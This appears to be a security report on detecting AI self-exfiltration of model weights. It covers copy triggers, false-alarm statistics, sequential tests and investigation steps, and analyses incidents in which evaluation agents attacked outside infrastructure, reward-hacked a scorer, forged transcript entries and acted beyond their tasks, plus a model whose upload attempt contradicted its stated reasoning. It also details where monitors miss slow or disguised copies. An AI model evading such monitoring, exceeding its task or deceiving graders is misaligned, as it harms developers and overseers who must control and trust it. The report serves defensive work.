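Normal demand also changes by 5 per cent, so the security team needs to compare the total bytes sent with the number of tokens customers receive, which the billing system already counts. Customer growth raises bytes and tokens together, so it cannot explain a lasting rise from 4.0 to 4.2 bytes per token across the fleet. A change in the message format or a shift towards languages that take up more bytes might explain it, and the engineering team can check both in an afternoon.

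Totals by destination are often clearer still, because answers go to many customers, while a stolen model normally has to end up complete in one place. One terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a customer who received that much would owe $2.5 million, so the sales department would know who they were.

Daily counters can miss slow transfers. A limit of 10 Mbit/s allows 108 GB a day, so a counter that resets at midnight would never show more than about 11 per cent of the 1 TB model. A running total for the same link would pass 1 TB on the tenth day. The counting period has to be longer than a copy would take at the limit, and ideally it should cover the whole time the model is worth stealing. A copy that takes two years matters less if the model is obsolete by then, though one with dangerous abilities may still be dangerous.

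### Triggers instead of clock hours

Checking for activity in the middle of the night, as security teams traditionally do, is mostly a waste of effort for weight copies, because routine copies happen at all hours. A training run that saves every 30 minutes makes 16 of its 48 daily saves between midnight and eight in the morning. Backup jobs are often scheduled for those hours, serving systems respond to users in every time zone, and AI agents work around the clock. The hour is worth checking when a person made the copy by hand, and it should be compared with that person's own habits.

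Nearly every routine copy has a cause that someone can look up, such as a scheduled save or a machine failure. That event should come before the copy and require that particular copy.

| Trigger | Independent record | What has to match | Ordinary reason for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save interval | Step counter and job settings | The run and step number | Busy storage |
| Failure | Health monitor | The failed machine and its replacement | Shortage of spare machines |
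| Release | Approved deployment order | The version and region | Rollout in stages over several days |
| Scaling event | Scheduler | The number and names of new machines | Failed transfers between neighbours |

The matching details are essential because large systems produce so many events that one will shortly precede almost any copy by chance. Suppose a training run has eight failures a day at random times. An unrelated copy still has about a 5 per cent chance of falling within ten minutes after one. If a serving fleet adds machines 100 times a day, the chance of a copy falling that soon after an addition is 50 per cent. If the system saves every 13 minutes, a save has almost certainly begun in the quarter of an hour before any copy.

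A server failure at 03:08 explains a copy at 03:10 only if the failed server belonged to the group that received the weights and the new machine is its assigned replacement. Each event can also justify only a limited number of copies. One failed server needs one replacement, so a second copy two minutes later remains unexplained unless the first attempt failed.

The order of events in the logs is only as reliable as the clocks. Suppose the health monitor logs a failure at 03:08, and the storage system logs the copy it supposedly caused at 03:10. If the monitor's clock runs three minutes ahead of the storage system's, the failure happened at 03:05 by the storage system's clock. If it runs three minutes behind, the failure happened at 03:11, after the copy. Developers can avoid this problem by synchronising all their machines to the same time source and logging any clock corrections. Investigators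 should compare the clocks before drawing conclusions from a gap of a few minutes.

### Suspicious patterns in the timing

A copy with no trigger is the most obvious thing to look for, because automated software copies weights in response to events. This is an inference from how routine systems work. There appear to be no published figures on how many ordinary copies at a real developer lack a recorded trigger, and researchers' manual copies alone could make the number large. The trigger for a delayed archive job is weeks back in the log. Before treating a copy as unexplained, an investigator should search further back and ask the owner of the account.

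Sometimes people record the trigger after the copy, as engineers may do with an urgent rollback. A late record raises the suspicion that somebody wrote it to explain a copy that had already raised questions. This too is mainly an inference, with some indirect support. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that a model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes, so a record that a model could have written does not prove a trigger. The time at which a separate system received the record is better evidence than the time written in it.

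A copy can also remain after the job that needed it has finished. An evaluation copy has no purpose once the tests are scored, and a rollout worker's copy has none after the training run ends. No experiment shows that self-exfiltration typically involves leftover copies, and innocent ones are extremely common. OpenAI found one even during its emergency clean-up in July. A leftover copy alone therefore calls for deletion and a note to its owner. It is more serious if something reads the copy after the job has finished, particularly if the reader sends it to another machine.

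Experiments support the remaining pattern, a copy made soon after news that the developer will retire or retrain the model. Apollo Research's tests and the retraining experiment with Claude 3 Opus both produced such attempts. Futurism mentions a similar case of an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive after learning it was being shut down.

All of these were staged tests of older models, and the researchers supplied both the news and the opportunity. The experiments are a good reason to monitor weight copies more closely in the days around such an announcement, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a current model would react this way in ordinary work. The relevant moment is when the news could have reached the model, which may be long after it reached the staff. It might never reach a model that serves customers and keeps no memory between conversations,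 while an agent that reads the company's planning documents could come across it before most employees do.

Retiring or retraining a model also produces many legitimate copies. Storage staff archive the old model, a training job reads it to start the retraining, and a researcher may save a version needed to reproduce a paper. The number of copies is therefore a poor sign of possible exfiltration in those weeks. Their destinations are more useful, because the serving fleet should be loading the successor, so demand for the old weights should be falling. A new full copy of the retiring model needs an explanation if it goes anywhere other than the archive, the retraining job or a researcher with an approved request.

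## Combining the signs and counting false alarms

Unfamiliar destinations, odd accounts, large volumes and strange hours all occur in ordinary copying. Because ordinary copies vastly outnumber real cases of self-exfiltration, nearly every alarm based on just one of these signs will be false, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

As an invented example, suppose a developer makes 100,000 copies of weights a day, and a model exfiltrates itself once in ten years. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 per cent of self-exfiltrations and 0.1 per cent of ordinary copies. Most security teams would be pleased with such a detector.

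Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(real | alarm) = P(alarm | real) × P(real) / P(alarm)

The developer makes 365 million copies in ten years, so the detector raises 365,000 false alarms, or 100 a day. It has a 90% chance of flagging the one real case.

0.9 / (365,000 + 0.9) = 0.0000025

An alarm thus has about a 2.5-in-a-million chance of being real, and nobody would investigate 100 a day on those odds.

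Suppose the developer applies the same detector only to copies that leave the weight boundary, of which there are 20 a day. Most have ordinary explanations, such as an encrypted backup going to an outside provider or a copy going to a new region that is missing from the inventory. Over ten years there are 73,000 copies across the boundary and 73 false alarms.

0.9 / (73 + 0.9) = 0.012

The chance that an alarm is real is now about 1.2 per cent, roughly 5,000 times higher, although the detector is no better. Self-exfiltration has to cross the boundary, so the narrower test misses no additional cases unless the copy takes a route the logs don't cover. Unapproved copies inside the boundary need a separate, less urgent check.

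Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the software would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Even if it caught every intrusion, it could flag at most one in 100,000 ordinary events for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

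Catching more of the real cases does little to raise the chance that an alarm is real. In the boundary example, a detector that caught every case would raise that chance only from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate would double it. The assumed frequency of real cases matters as much as the false-alarm rate, but it is a guess, since no case has been publicly confirmed outside a test. If self-exfiltration happened once a century, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

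One false alarm every 50 days is a light workload, but staff may still stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He concluded from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships that most would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, and this one would be wrong almost 99 per cent of the time. Regular test transfers of random data would at least give staff some alarms that they were right to act on. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea of what a "low" false-alarm rate means in practice.

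### Signs that change together

Each sign is weak alone, but several together would be much stronger evidence if they were independent. Suppose they are, and that among ordinary copies leaving the boundary, one in 100 has an unusual destination, one in 100 an unusual volume and one in 100 an unusual time. All three would then coincide in one ordinary copy in a million, or an average of 0.07 copies in ten years. If the one real case shows all three signs, an alarm that requires all three would be about 93 per cent likely to be real.

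But the signs are not independent, because one event can cause all of them. Opening a new region, for example, makes the destination, volume and timing unusual at once. If one in 1,000 boundary-crossing copies belongs to such an opening, 73 routine copies in ten years show all three signs. The chance that an alarm is real then falls to 1.4 per cent, because multiplying the signs as if they were independent overstated the evidence a thousandfold.

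The investigator should look for a common cause before counting the signs as separate evidence. The new machines and the volume and timing of the transfer add almost no information if a plan to open the region predates the copy. The investigator should then look for things the opening doesn't explain, such as a copied model version that the plan omits.

Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues tested a similar remedy in *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection*. Their detector examined requests that programs made to the operating system and scored each one in four ways, including the length of its text and the mix of characters. Detectors usually add such scores up, which treats them as independent. The researchers instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each part. The network could allow for the mix of characters being a poor guide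 when the text is short. When both methods were set to catch every attack in the test, the network raised half as many false alarms as adding up the scores did.

The test covered attacks on only four programs, in a simulated dataset that other researchers had criticised. Kruegel and colleagues also based the probabilities on their own knowledge of the field. A developer would have to estimate the probabilities for region openings in the same way, and may have seen only a handful of openings.

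A cruder method needs no such probabilities. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) studies scores whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. Such a score can reach 100 in at most one ordinary case in 100. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of a gambler who bets that something is wrong, in a game that is fair if nothing is. *E-values* proves that averaging these scores always preserves the limit on false alarms, however the signs depend on one another. Multiplying them preserves it only if the scores are independent or if each still averages at most 1 given the ones before it.

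In the region example, each unusual sign scores 100 and each normal one scores 0. A copy with three unusual signs has an average score of 100, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most one in 100. The product of the scores is a million, which would imply a rate of one in a million. The true rate was one in 1,000, so averaging was too cautious by a factor of ten, while multiplying understated the rate by a factor of a thousand. Neither method is very satisfactory for an alarm that might shut down a training run, so finding the common cause is worth the effort.

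### Fixed rules, learned baselines and approved jobs

A fixed rule might raise an alarm whenever more than 600 GB goes from the checkpoint store to an unlisted address. Rules like this are easy to explain and test, but they go out of date. If the developer starts to store the one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, a complete copy takes up only 500 GB and no longer sets off the alarm. Axelsson warned in an earlier version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), that fixed rules cannot adapt to change and that making them more general causes more false alarms. Rules also cover only what their designers thought of. In a large test for DARPA, the American defence research agency, rule-based systems detected a much smaller share of the attacks that were new to them.

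Some monitoring software learns a baseline of normal activity from past logs and flags departures from it. A learned baseline can catch kinds of copying that nobody foresaw, but it also leads to false alarms about harmless new activity. In the test by Kruegel and colleagues, the remaining false alarms came from legitimate requests that differed from very uniform training data. A release system that has served the same five regions for a year produces equally uniform data, so copying weights to a sixth region will set off the alarm. The software can also miss copies it should flag, which is harder to notice. If a forgotten script was already copying weights to a research machine every night when the software learned its baseline, the software will treat that copying as normal.

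Learned detectors have a poor record outside the laboratory. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson observed that companies rarely used them in operations, despite extensive research. A later review of ten years of leading security papers, introduced in Communications of the ACM's *Research Highlights*, still found major pitfalls in how researchers designed and evaluated such systems.

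With job matching, software looks for an approved job, failure or release that requires each copy. Kruegel and colleagues similarly suggested that detectors use outside records to separate unusual but legitimate activity from attacks. A match also gives the investigator a checkable reason, which a statistical score does not.

Job matching depends on good records. If 1 per cent of the 20 daily boundary-crossing copies have no matching job, the developer has 73 unexplained copies a year instead of 73 in a decade. A vaguely worded job, such as "move weights as needed", matches almost anything, so copies that should be flagged can go unflagged. Matching also cannot catch an agent that misuses an approved job. There appear to be no published tests of job matching on weight copies, so its real false-alarm rate is unknown.

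Job matching still seems the best place to start, because most routine copies are automated and the jobs that make them already leave records. A learned baseline can then rank the copies that match no job. Fixed rules are best kept for the few things that should never happen, such as a training sandbox reading from the checkpoint store.

### Sequential tests

Checking every copy separately produces false alarms that add up. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 independent checks have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer with 20 boundary-crossing copies a day reaches 1,000 checks in 50 days. Separate checks also miss a small excess that lasts for weeks, because the excess on any single day is too small to trigger an alarm.

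A sequential test keeps a running score instead. Suppose that on one link, unexplained copies normally turn up on no more than one day in 20, whatever happened on the days before. The score starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 4.8 after a day with an unexplained copy and by 0.8 after a day without one. In normal conditions the average factor is at most

0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 100 to 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. If unexplained copies turn up on Monday, Tuesday, Saturday and Sunday of the first week, the score reaches 4.8⁴ × 0.8³, or about 272, and the alarm goes off on Sunday. None of those days would be remarkable alone.

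*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) applied a test of this kind to the answers that a serving machine sends to users. The test was set to allow at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. It raised none on 1,000 streams of normal answers for each of four models. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, raised false alarms on at least 98 per cent of the normal streams.

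The comparison slightly disadvantages the simpler rule. Its source, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, classifies single tokens but does not specify how to combine the results over time, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to choose a method themselves. They also drew all 1,000 streams for each model from the same 250 answers, which makes the absence of false alarms weaker evidence than it seems. The proof behind the limit is a stronger reason to trust it, but it applies only while the users' requests, model, hardware and software resemble those used to calibrate the test. Few false alarms also do not guarantee good detection, and the test missed some of the simulated leaks.

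The calibration requirement would be even harder to meet for weight copies. Opening a region could produce unexplained copies five days in a row, which would break the one-in-20 assumption even though nothing was wrong. The developer would have to suspend the score during planned changes and recalibrate it afterwards, using data from a period when the developer is confident nobody was stealing weights.

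Developers can also limit false alarms by setting a minimum average time between them. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe tests that guarantee this minimum without an exact statistical description of normal traffic, which no developer is likely to have. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these as the first tests with a proven limit of this kind for many problems where such a description is unavailable. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), methods that control the probability of a false alarm often take longer to detect a real change. A team that can handle a false alarm every few months should therefore probably set a minimum average time between them.

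*E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to set the alarm level for AI agents' action records using past runs. The developer notes the highest score each normal run reached at any step and sets the alarm level above all but a small share of these scores. If that share is 0.5 per cent and the developer allows another 0.5 per cent for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent.

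All these tests need repeated evidence, so they suit slow leaks and small daily excesses. They are little help against a single 1 TB copy, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry out in 13 minutes. To detect such a copy, a developer needs a criterion it can apply to one event.

### A criterion and four grades

The criterion and grades below are this report's own synthesis, as is the earlier table of verdicts on destination and access path. Nobody has tried any of them on a real developer's logs.

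Concern is warranted when a usable set of weights, or a base model plus its updates, reaches an unapproved location and no job, failure or release explains the copy.

"Usable" excludes single shards, adapters without their base model, and encrypted files whose key the recipient cannot get. It includes a set of weight updates if the recipient may already have the base model. When investigators cannot tell whether a set is complete, they should treat it as complete until they have counted the pieces. "Unapproved" is judged against the inventory as it stood before the copy began. An event "accounts for" a copy only if it required those weights to be copied to that place and that number of times.

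| Grade | What the investigator finds | Response | Likely cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | An approved place, and an event that accounts for the copy | Accept and log | None |
| Irregular | An approved place, but a missing record or a sign that doesn't fit | Let the copy finish and get an explanation the same day | An hour of somebody's time |
| Unauthorised internal copy | Usable weights on a company machine outside the boundary, and nothing to account for them | Contain the copy and suspend the account | A lost day's work for a researcher |
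| Possible exfiltration | Usable weights in a place outside the developer's control, or on their way there, and nothing to account for them | Cut the connection, withhold keys and updates, and call the incident team | Idle chips or interrupted service |

A borrowed credential calls for containment whatever the grade. The criterion would miss some misconduct, such as an agent replacing a model in place, as in Irregular's experiment.

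Blocking a legitimate restore leaves all the job's chips waiting from the first minute, which costs $20,000 an hour for the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. A blocked save usually costs less. If a run saves every 30 minutes and fails every three hours on average, there is about a one-in-six chance of a failure before the next save. That failure would wipe out an extra half-hour of work worth $10,000, so one blocked save costs about $1,700 on average. Each further save the team blocks costs more, and if the training job stops to wait for the save, blocking it costs as much as blocking a restore.

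These costs can be weighed against the chance that an alarm is real. If that chance is 1.2 per cent, an hour's block that costs $20,000 is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than about $1.6 million, and a leading model's weights are surely worth more than that. If the chance is 2.5 in a million, the loss would have to be about $8 billion.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for ordinary break-ins. Acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting is risky with weights, because a copy can finish before anyone decides whether to stop it. Slowing the transfer may be a better compromise. At 10 megabits per second, only 750 MB gets through in the ten minutes it takes to phone the owner, and a legitimate job can usually continue from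 the same point afterwards. Slowing is still a poor choice for a restore that goes only to the job's approved machines, because their chips would sit idle in the meantime.

### Three copies judged by all four signs

The three cases below are hypothetical and use the one-trillion-parameter model.

| | Recovery restore in a new region | Researcher's evaluation copy | Agent's transfer to a rented machine |
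|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | A region approved last week | A laboratory server outside the weight boundary | A machine that never registered as a rollout worker |
| Access path | The training job's account, started by an administrator | The researcher's own account and a general file-copying program | The agent's own identity, plus a rental password it found in a file |
| Volume | 14 TB, divided among the job's machines | 2 TB, a complete 16-bit copy | 1 TB, then 10 GB every ten minutes |
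| Timing | 16 minutes after a power failure | Late on Saturday, with no recorded trigger | Just after an order to add eight machines |
| Grade | Expected | Unauthorised internal copy | Possible exfiltration |

In the restore, the power failure explains the new machines, the manual start and the sudden 14 TB copy, which look alarming together. The investigator confirms that the failed cluster was running this job, that the new machines are reading its latest complete checkpoint, and that the region was approved before the failure. If someone had added the region to the inventory only that night, the people who ordered it would have to confirm it. In the meantime, the security team could contain the copy by closing the region's outside connections while training continues.

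Ten minutes later, a single machine in the same region reads the 2 TB weights file. The power failure doesn't explain this read, because the job has already loaded everything it needs. The read counts as irregular until someone finds an evaluation request or another record that explains it.

The researcher's copy is almost certainly innocent, but it meets the criterion because the weights are complete, the server is unapproved and no record explains the transfer. On Sunday morning the researcher says the copy was for a paper due on Monday and shows the security team a set of test scores. The scores make the explanation believable, but the server is still not a suitable place for the weights. The team checks whether anything left the server overnight, moves the test to an approved machine and wipes the copy, along with any copies made by the nightly backup. Calling the incident team would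 have been excessive, because the weights were still on a machine the developer controlled.

The agent's transfer is the hardest to judge, because its task covered copying weights to rented machines. An engineer had told it to add eight rollout workers, and all eight registered and began returning answers. The unregistered machine is a ninth, whose owner is unknown. It has returned nothing, and the updates keep its copy of the model current. Over a 50-gigabit connection, the first terabyte would have arrived in under three minutes, so the team is probably too late to stop that transfer. The team can still stop the updates, revoke the password and ask the cloud provider to isolate the machine and preserve its disk.

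The provider may reply that the machine belongs to the developer's own account and that its registration failed because of a network fault. The team would then lower the grade to an unauthorised internal copy. They would still have to suspend the agent's access, because nobody had given the agent the password, and trace its actions to find out why it rented a ninth machine.

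## Finding out whether a model, a person or a fault made the copy

In the last example, an agent rented a ninth machine that nobody had ordered, and a full copy of the model ended up on it. The security team can use the grade to decide how quickly to act, but not to work out whether the agent, somebody using its account or a broken script was responsible. The records that could show this may already be disappearing, because agents, automatic deletion and the team's own repairs can all erase them.

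### The order of the inquiry

1. Preserve the logs. The team copies the transfer logs, key records, job settings and agent transcripts to storage that no suspected account can change, and suspends automatic deletion.
2. Contain the destination without wiping it. The team cuts the machine's connections, revokes the credentials it used and saves its memory and disk.
3. Work out what moved. The team lists the shards and versions, removes duplicates and compares the rest with the manifest.
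4. Trace the copy to its first instruction, going back from the copying program to the account, the session, the job and the request or rule that started it.
5. Match the agent's transcript with records the agent could not have written, such as counters on network equipment.
6. Test the rival explanations, looking first for evidence that would rule out the favourite.

If the copy is still running, the team has to do the first two steps at the same time and needs a time limit. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

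OpenAI's response to the July intrusion at Hugging Face shows why investigators should preserve evidence before cleaning up. The agents had used an account at an outside storage service to hold stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI's staff preserved these files while removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them, which helped connect the two companies' investigations.

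Other records were less secure. OpenAI saved the contents of the agents' main message board on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held it. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they cannot rule it out.

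A raw count of pieces can also mislead. The message board's 1.2 million relevant entries came to only about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, because the agents had broken the files into fragments. Weights also arrive in pieces, and if those pieces are encrypted, they will not match any checksum in the registry. The investigator then has to rely on their total size, their timing and any surviving record of the program that encrypted them.

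The first instruction may have come from another agent. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Names on the board didn't reliably show who had sent a message, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. Investigators should therefore use session identities to trace instructions back until they reach a decision that no earlier instruction required. In the example, the engineer's order covered only eight machines, so investigators still need to explain the ninth.

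### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What the records should show | How it might account for the ninth machine |
|---|---|---|
| A misconfigured rule | The same mistake whenever the rule applies, often after a change to the settings | A script replaced a worker that was slow to register |
| An employee's shortcut | The employee's own login or request, and a destination connected with their work | An engineer asked the agent for a spare in a chat message and never recorded it |
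| A human thief | A login from an unfamiliar place, reads of other valuable files, and a destination unconnected with any project | Somebody used the agent's account, and its transcript contains no order for the machine |
| An agent exceeding an assigned task | An obstacle in the task, then a copy that helps to overcome it | The agent expected a worker to fail and rented a spare to finish on time |
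| An agent acting to preserve or spread itself | A copy that does nothing for the task and may include the agent's harness and notes | The machine started another instance of the agent and took no work from the training job |

These predictions are inferences from the routine copies and experiments described earlier, and nobody can yet check the last row against a real case.

A faulty rule is usually the easiest explanation to test. Engineers can repeat the trigger on an isolated system with a dummy file, and if a ninth machine appears again, they have probably found the cause. If an employee may have made the copy, the security team can ask them, but should still check the answer against the chat log and the time of the request.

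If a thief is using an employee's password, the account's other activity around the same time is likely to be the clearest sign. An employee rushing to finish a paper has little reason to read the signing keys and source code as well. A thief can also work through an agent by planting instructions in a document it will read, so investigators also need to check what the agent read shortly before it made the copy.

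More than one explanation can be true of the same copy. If a network fault led the agent to exceed its task, the developer has to repair the fault and restrict the agent.

### Separating an overreaching agent from one trying to spread

An agent that copies weights for its assigned task and one that is trying to exfiltrate itself might use the same account, run the same commands and send the weights to the same machine. The most useful difference is whether the copy helped with the task. A spare rollout worker plausibly helps a training job finish on time, but an inference server that receives no requests from the job does not.

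A copy that sits idle after the task ends is weak evidence of self-exfiltration, but one that restarts after staff shut it down, or sends itself on, is much harder to explain as routine. So is a copy that arrives with the agent's harness and prompt, as the copies in Palisade's tests did.

Concealment alone does not show that an agent was attempting self-exfiltration. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts in which at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In every case they saw, the agent was trying to fool the test's scoring software, which it believed would check how it had found the answer. An agent that hides a copy may likewise be worried about failing its task, so investigators need to find out whom it was trying to deceive.

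Suppose, for illustration, that the team first considers overreach 1,000 times as likely as an attempt to spread. It then finds that the copy kept running after the task ended, which it judges 50 times as likely if the agent was trying to spread. The odds still favour overreach by 20 to 1. If the team also finds that the agent's harness was copied, and judges that 40 times as likely if the agent was trying to spread, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of spreading. This calculation treats the two findings as independent, which they may not be. An agent that sets up a helper to speed up its work would copy the harness, and might also forget to shut the helper down.

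Investigators can get stronger evidence by rerunning the agent in isolation from the same starting point. They change one condition, such as news of its retirement or access to a spare machine, and see whether the copying stops. The retraining experiment with Claude 3 Opus used a similar comparison. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in its products. That suggests circumstances had a large effect, though it doesn't identify any particular agent's motive.

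Such reruns need the original model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the intrusion, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This was sensible containment, but it removed what may be the best way to test a motive. A developer could keep one encrypted copy for supervised reruns on an isolated machine.

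### What Hugging Face saw and when OpenAI recognised its agents

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from a weekend of automated activity without identifying the model behind them.

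In the commentator Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, the first action the company recovered dates from 02:28 UTC on July 9, the agents entered its production systems on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13. A victim may have a detailed record of what an intruding agent did and still be unable to tell who was running the agent.

OpenAI had much better evidence but was slow to connect it. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, they found that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal package server, which supplied software to agents. They replaced the server, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on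 several such signs.

After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems led staff back to ExploitGym. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until July 20, when three details matched:

- OpenAI had found two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response.
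- The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- Both investigations had found the same outside storage account.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Identifying the agents required comparing both companies' records. A developer that hears of an agent intrusion elsewhere should search its own outbound connections the same day, even if it has no reason to suspect its models. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI built that monitoring knowing what to look for.

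Other developers have also reported agents that acted outside their test environments.

### What the reports found about motive

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents looked for solutions online.

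Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the scoring software. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that served as answers, but they believed the scorer would reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also think the two motives were often hard to separate, so the disagreement with OpenAI is small. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira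 of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' conduct fits self-preservation poorly. Several volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chance of passing the test or end their run, because the results might help the others. One accepted an experiment whose terms included "permadeath". Agents nearing the end of their runs also passed their notes to successors, which kept the work going but did not keep the original agent running.

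Neither report establishes how these agents would have behaved if threatened with retirement or retraining. METR had proposed that investigators ask whether an agent would do something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder, but that question was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

### Why stated reasoning is not enough

The transcripts are valuable because the agents were often blunt about what they were doing. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found few signs of agents trying to deceive people, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. If an agent had planned to copy its weights to survive, an investigator might well have found the plan written plainly in the transcripts.

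But the record of actions was not fully reliable, because agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such false entries, although all those the researchers found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs seen by its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts Wijk and colleagues describe, unless the two reports cover different logs or attempts. For a copy of weights, the storage log and network counters should take precedence over the transcript.

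The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent disguised a harmful code change, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Investigators would do better to also use a model from a different developer and to read the decisive passages themselves.

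### Whether any weights left OpenAI

Neither report describes anyone copying model weights or rules it out. OpenAI lists what the agents took from Hugging Face and its users, including private code, credentials, parts of private datasets and a 731 MB file from a cybersecurity benchmark. That is the largest file whose size OpenAI gives, and it is less than a thousandth the size of a 1 TB model. OpenAI has not published the size of the research model.

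It is less certain what happened on OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and attached a copy of a worker machine's disk. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these secrets gave access to model weights. Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to July 13, and their remit didn't include the extent of the security compromise.

The absence of weights from such a detailed list is reasonable evidence that OpenAI found no such copy, but weaker evidence that none exists. The agents also had little reason to make one, given their motives. OpenAI could largely settle whether a copy exists by comparing every read of the relevant checkpoints, and every release of their keys, with the data that left its network between July 8 and July 20. It has not said in its report whether it has done this.

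### Cohere's unexplained upload

The Canadian AI company Cohere reported a much smaller case in October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) says that Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then inspected the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

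The file contained short placeholder text, not weights, but the case is useful because the model's stated reasoning contradicted what it did next. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have concluded there was no upload to look for.

Cohere offered two explanations, a harmless remnant of the model's training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba's servers, and said that only the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right. Outside researchers favoured the harmless explanation. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains that Alibaba may have trained the model on practice tasks that routinely saved files to the company's cloud, in which case the model could have learned to do this by default.

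A mechanism for calling home should use a working address that somebody controls and send useful information, while a habit learned in training could produce meaningless files and addresses that lead nowhere. Cohere looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it fill in the rest. Some of the addresses it supplied belonged to Alibaba. Critics objected that the partial command steered the model towards such addresses, though Cohere says the original attempt happened without one.

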